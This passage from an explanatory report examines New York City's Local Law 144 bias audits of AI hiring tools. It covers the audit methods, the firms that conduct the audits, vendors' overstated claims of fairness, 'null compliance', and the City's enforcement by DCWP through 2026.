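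In one of the missed cases, candidates of two or more ethnicities had a ratio of 0.85 at the median but 0.75 at the real cut-off. AucDI was 0.83 and would also have missed the gap. PfDI was 0.65 and would have caught it, but it also gave the same false alarm as the median. Neither measure is a substitute for knowing the real cut-off, which Filippi and colleagues advise auditors to test where they can.

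Detecting discrimination is difficult when many employers share an audit, because each may choose its own cut-off. In the Harver Platform audit, the figures apply to a cut-off at the 46th percentile, but customers can change both the cut-off and the weight of each part of the assessment. An employer with a stricter cut-off learns little from these figures. Auditors can report results for several cut-offs, as DCI did in its 2023 audit for Burlington, but the impact ratio depends more on chance when fewer people pass.

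### "Fair and unbiased"

Vendors sometimes claim far more than an audit can support. Harver introduces the audit of the pymetrics assessments by stating that the findings ensure its tools are "fair and unbiased". Another vendor, Sense, wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". Gerchick and colleagues point out that the public version of Sense's audit omitted the size of each group and the number of candidates whose race or sex was unknown. Warden AI's audit of a tool from Beamery used only test data, and its online dashboard marked every result green, for "clear".

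BABL AI gives each tool a "pass" on several criteria. It passed a tool from Eightfold even though most candidates' race or sex was missing, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which BABL AI had failed a tool on any criterion. One reason may be that the firm, by its own description, writes the final report after the company has met its criteria.

BABL AI's 2025 report on the Harver Platform shows that passing an audit establishes little about bias. Harver ran the tests itself, and BABL AI inspected documents and samples of the data, watched some of the procedures and interviewed staff. A company doesn't fail for a ratio below 0.8 if it can justify the result. Men of two or more races had a ratio of 0.75 because the tool recommended six of the eight, and one more recommendation would have raised it to 0.875. The audit compared all the other racial groups with the best-performing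 one, which had 12 members.

BABL AI's audit of Harver exceeds the legal minimum. BABL AI also checked that someone at Harver was accountable for the risk of bias and that the company had assessed that risk. It stated that it did not certify the model as "bias-free". Gerchick and colleagues would still like auditors to reach an overall verdict that job seekers can understand, under clear guidelines published with the audit.

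## Who carries out the audits, and why are so few published?

The market for Local Law 144 audits is small, and three firms produced more than half of the 44 reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected. Holistic AI and DCI Consulting Group each produced 20%, and BABL AI produced 16%. The reports came from 31 organizations and covered tools from 22 vendors.

The researchers found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. More than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, often with some automated processing, according to an industry report the researchers cite. The gap is large, even though not all of that software falls under the law and some of the companies may not hire in New York.

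### What the auditors sell

A basic audit consists of a table of rates and impact ratios with a few notes on the data. More elaborate audits, such as BABL AI's audit of the Harver Platform, mostly add checks on how a company manages its tool. Gerchick and colleagues found that nearly every audit covered only the demographic categories the law requires, so readers seldom learn how older or disabled applicants fare.

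For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other specialists in the second half of 2023. Some prepared companies for an audit, such as by helping them collect the right data. Others did the calculations and wrote the report, advised clients on reducing bias, or certified that an audit had been done properly. Many offered several of these services.

Two interviewees who got companies "audit ready" refused to call themselves auditors. They said broader advice on managing AI paid better than help with the audit alone and could also prepare clients for other laws, such as the European Union's AI Act. For firms like these, Local Law 144 is partly a way to find customers for other work.

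Clients have little basis for comparing auditors. The interviewees cited backgrounds in social statistics, software engineering, human resources and occupational psychology. No standard applied to all of them, though one organization followed an international standard for assurance work and draft criteria from another participant in the study.

### Who pays, and what that does to independence

The company that commissions an audit pays for it. This is often the vendor, which usually holds the data and can use one audit for many customers. Five of the 19 audits that Groves and colleagues found before their interviews came from vendors, though the law does not require vendors to publish anything. An employer that meets the conditions for sharing data can post its vendor's audit as its own.

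This saves employers money, but it lets the vendor choose who examines its product. Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 successor for 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and almost all used the same auditor as before. Keeping an auditor who knows the tool is convenient, but the prospect of another contract gives the auditor a reason to please the client, and the city's independence rules do not remove that incentive.

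Two of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed thought the fee could compromise an auditor's independence. The interviewees disagreed about whether an auditor should give advice. Some saw no conflict, and one said a good audit was possible only after working closely with clients to improve their data. Others thought an auditor should assess a tool without telling the client how to fix it. Two pointed to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 US law that bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit.

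Some employers had their own staff do the audit, arguing that a separate department was independent. Under the city's rules, an employer's own employees cannot be its auditors, so such an audit would not count.

### Getting the data

The employer must obtain the audit, but the auditor often needs records that only the vendor has. One interviewee called vendors' cooperation "one of the biggest obstacles" to compliance and described having to be aggressive to get the data. Two others said non-disclosure agreements between vendors and employers had blocked access.

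Some clients also handed over little data until the first results pointed to a problem. One interviewee compared clients' reactions to the stages of grief, starting with the claim that they must have sent the wrong data. Another described clients who did not record ethnicity or gender and concluded that their tools could not be biased. One client without gender data assumed that half its applicants were women, because about half the US population is. Interviewees also said that auditors inferred race and gender from names, although the city forbids it.

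Even an auditor with full access must decide which records to use, and DCWP's guidance was little help in making that choice. One interviewee said that a dishonest auditor "could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Readers of the published summary would have trouble noticing, because it contains totals and not the underlying records.

The interviews cover only the law's first six months, and some firms with published audits declined to take part. The interviews show problems that can occur but don't establish how common they are.

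### Missing audits and "null compliance"

Few audits appeared at first. *NYC AI Audit Law* (Fleischer-Black) reported finding five companies' results after the law came into force. In a later, larger search for *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students acted as job seekers and checked the websites of 391 employers. Eighteen employers (5%) had posted an audit report, and 13 (3%) had posted a notice that they used an automated hiring tool.

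These figures do not mean that 95% of the employers broke the law. An outsider who finds no audit usually can't tell whether the employer needed one. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". The term describes what the public knows, not what the employer has done. They list seven possible explanations, which have different legal consequences:

| Why an outsider finds no audit or notice | Has the employer broken the law? |
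|---|---|
| It does not use a covered tool | No |
| It uses one but has not heard of the law | Yes |
| It has decided that the law does not cover its tool | Only if it is wrong |
| It is still looking or waiting for an auditor | Yes, if it already uses the tool |
| It has an audit but keeps the results private | Yes, if it uses the tool |
| It sends candidates the notice by e-mail or post | No, but it must still publish the audit |
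| It has posted the documents where they are hard to find | Possibly, since the audit summary must be easy to find |

Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some employers had also stopped using the tools, even though the city was not enforcing the law. These employers no longer need an audit, but their applicants may not be better off. Human recruiters can be biased too, and no law requires employers to publish figures on them.

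Employers also have a financial reason not to publish. Wright and colleagues put the maximum penalty at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day, while a federal case or private lawsuit over discrimination could cost much more. If an employer thought it had a 1% chance of paying that maximum, its expected cost would be only $5,475 a year. Publishing a low impact ratio could help someone sue. When Wright and colleagues wrote, no federal agency had offered employers protection for publishing an audit under a local law.

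This may be one reason 96% of the impact ratios in their collection were above 0.8. If employers with low ratios keep them private, the published audits make hiring tools look fairer than they are.

### The dispute over which tools count

Null compliance arises largely because the law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. Suppose two employers license the same résumé software. One interviews whoever gets the highest scores, so it needs an audit. The other gives the score and a recruiter's opinion equal weight, so it does not. If neither posts an audit, applicants and researchers can't tell from the websites which employer needed one.

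Groves and colleagues read the 46 public comments from the last round of rule-making, in January 2023. Civil society groups repeatedly asked DCWP to remove the "substantially assist" test, warning that employers would use it to exempt themselves. Companies wanted to keep it, and DCWP did. Vendors also lobbied for exceptions and more control over the audits, and one hiring platform proposed letting an internal team replace the independent auditor.

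Several auditors later complained in interviews about the scope. One said clients often asked first whether the audit was a good use of resources. Interviewees who knew how the law had been drafted said vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition. Some of the researchers behind the paper had submitted comments as part of civil society groups, so they were not neutral in this dispute.

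Businesses argue that a broad definition would burden companies that use ordinary software. Tomkowitz (2026) made this argument for the US Chamber of Commerce against a newer set of city bills in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*. The Chamber wants lawmakers to focus on clearly defined, high-risk uses and to settle the standards before enforcement begins. DCWP postponed enforcement of Local Law 144 twice so that it could settle the rules first.

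Whether the law covers a tool depends on how much weight an employer gives its result, which outsiders cannot see. The city could have written a narrow definition that was easier to check by limiting the law to certain kinds of software, such as programs that score or rank applicants.

### What the State Comptroller found

DCWP can ask employers questions that researchers cannot, but it asked few in the law's first two years. The New York State Comptroller's office examined DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* gives a detailed account. Timko and Schmidt wrote it for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement.

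DCWP relied mainly on complaints, so the state auditors called 311, the city's information and complaints line, to test whether a complaint would reach DCWP. According to DLA Piper, 75% of the test calls about hiring tools were misrouted and never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. The city's website did not clearly explain how to file this kind of complaint either.

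The state auditors also checked DCWP's review of 32 companies. DCWP had found one problem, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential violations in the same group. These concerned audit quality, auditor independence, the data and methods, and how the companies had posted the results. DCWP had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which had agreed to help.

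Gerchick and colleagues' results also suggest that DCWP missed problems. Employers must post the date they began using a tool, but the researchers could not find that date for 86% of the audits they studied.

All 32 companies came from lists of published audits compiled by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union. The review therefore excluded employers that committed the more serious violation of using a covered tool without publishing an audit.

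DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The first claim is weak because DCWP had not searched systematically for violations and many complaints may never have reached it. Applicants are also unlikely to complain about software they do not know an employer is using.

The point about resources is stronger. Mayuga (2025), DCWP's commissioner at the time, told the City Council in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to make up for this when the law passed. Mayuga also said that DCWP had received few complaints and took an "education-first approach".

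DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to direct complaints properly, train staff, monitor whether companies renew their audits each year and consult the technology office. It also agreed to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate, which could help show how much weight recruiters give the scores.

However, DCWP declined to study why it receives so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints. It also would not commit to investigating all the potential violations the state auditors had found. Employers can therefore expect closer scrutiny if they publish an audit, but may still go unnoticed if they publish nothing and nobody complains.

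### Enforcement in 2026

DCWP has since become more aggressive. Mayor Zohran Mamdani, who took office in January 2026, appointed Sam Levine as commissioner. Levine had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden. There he worked on hidden fees, subscriptions and alleged discrimination by AI, according to Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026).

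The agency also has more money. Levine (2026), in *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*, told the City Council in May that the proposed budget for the coming fiscal year was about $78.5 million. It allowed for 561 staff, the most in the agency's history, while the agency had 409 at the time. Levine said the first new positions would go towards implementing major new laws, so the increase may not help with Local Law 144, which dates from 2021.

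Levine's list of cases in May included $5 million from three delivery apps over workers' pay and $1.5 million from Dunkin' and Taco Bell franchisees over work schedules. DCWP had also won almost $1 million in restitution for people exploited by employment agencies. None of the cases was under Local Law 144, and no penalty under that law in 2026 is publicly known.

That could change. In November 2026, WilmerHale named algorithmic decision-making as one of Levine's early priorities and reported that DCWP had created a research and analytics division for complex investigations. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that Levine had set out a plan to regulate AI partly by enforcing existing laws, in a speech shortly before a City Council hearing on October 5. Local Law 144 is an obvious candidate for enforcement, since DCWP already has the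 Comptroller's list of potential violations.

### What else could change demand

The hearing concerned a package of AI bills, but it is not clear that any would increase demand for bias audits. The terms that the US Chamber of Commerce criticised as too broad, including "AI provider", "chatbot" and "AI advertisement", are not specific to hiring. Some of the bills would reward whistleblowers or let individuals sue, two methods of enforcement that Local Law 144 lacks. Later that month, The Chief's *Bill would study effects of AI on public-sector workers* reported that council members were also considering research into AI's effects on city workers.

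O'Neil expects laws in Illinois and Connecticut to create new demand by requiring audits from 2027, but the available accounts of those laws do not confirm such a requirement. The National Law Review describes the Illinois law as dealing with disclosure and discrimination. The state's human rights department published draft rules but had postponed the rulemaking by mid-June 2026, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) describes a Connecticut requirement for disclosure rather than outside testing of hiring tools. It took effect in October 2026 and requires employers planning mass layoffs to disclose whether AI contributed to them.

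Federal policy is moving away from enforcing the ban on disparate impact. Mills reports that a June 2026 federal memo argued that such enforcement contradicts Title VII, the main federal law against discrimination at work. Companies that fear federal regulators less have less reason to pay for a voluntary audit, and ORCAA had already lost its private clients in 2025. The policy change could also make employers more willing to publish the audits that New York requires, since a low ratio would be less likely to prompt a federal investigation, though they would still have to consider private lawsuits and state regulators.

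Lawsuits against vendors could matter more. One issue in *Mobley v. Workday* is whether a company that supplies a hiring tool can face discrimination claims under state law. *Kistler v. Eightfold AI* concerns whether scoring applicants makes a vendor subject to the federal law on consumer reports. If courts hold vendors responsible for discrimination, they will have a reason to test their tools job by job, whether or not New York enforces its law.
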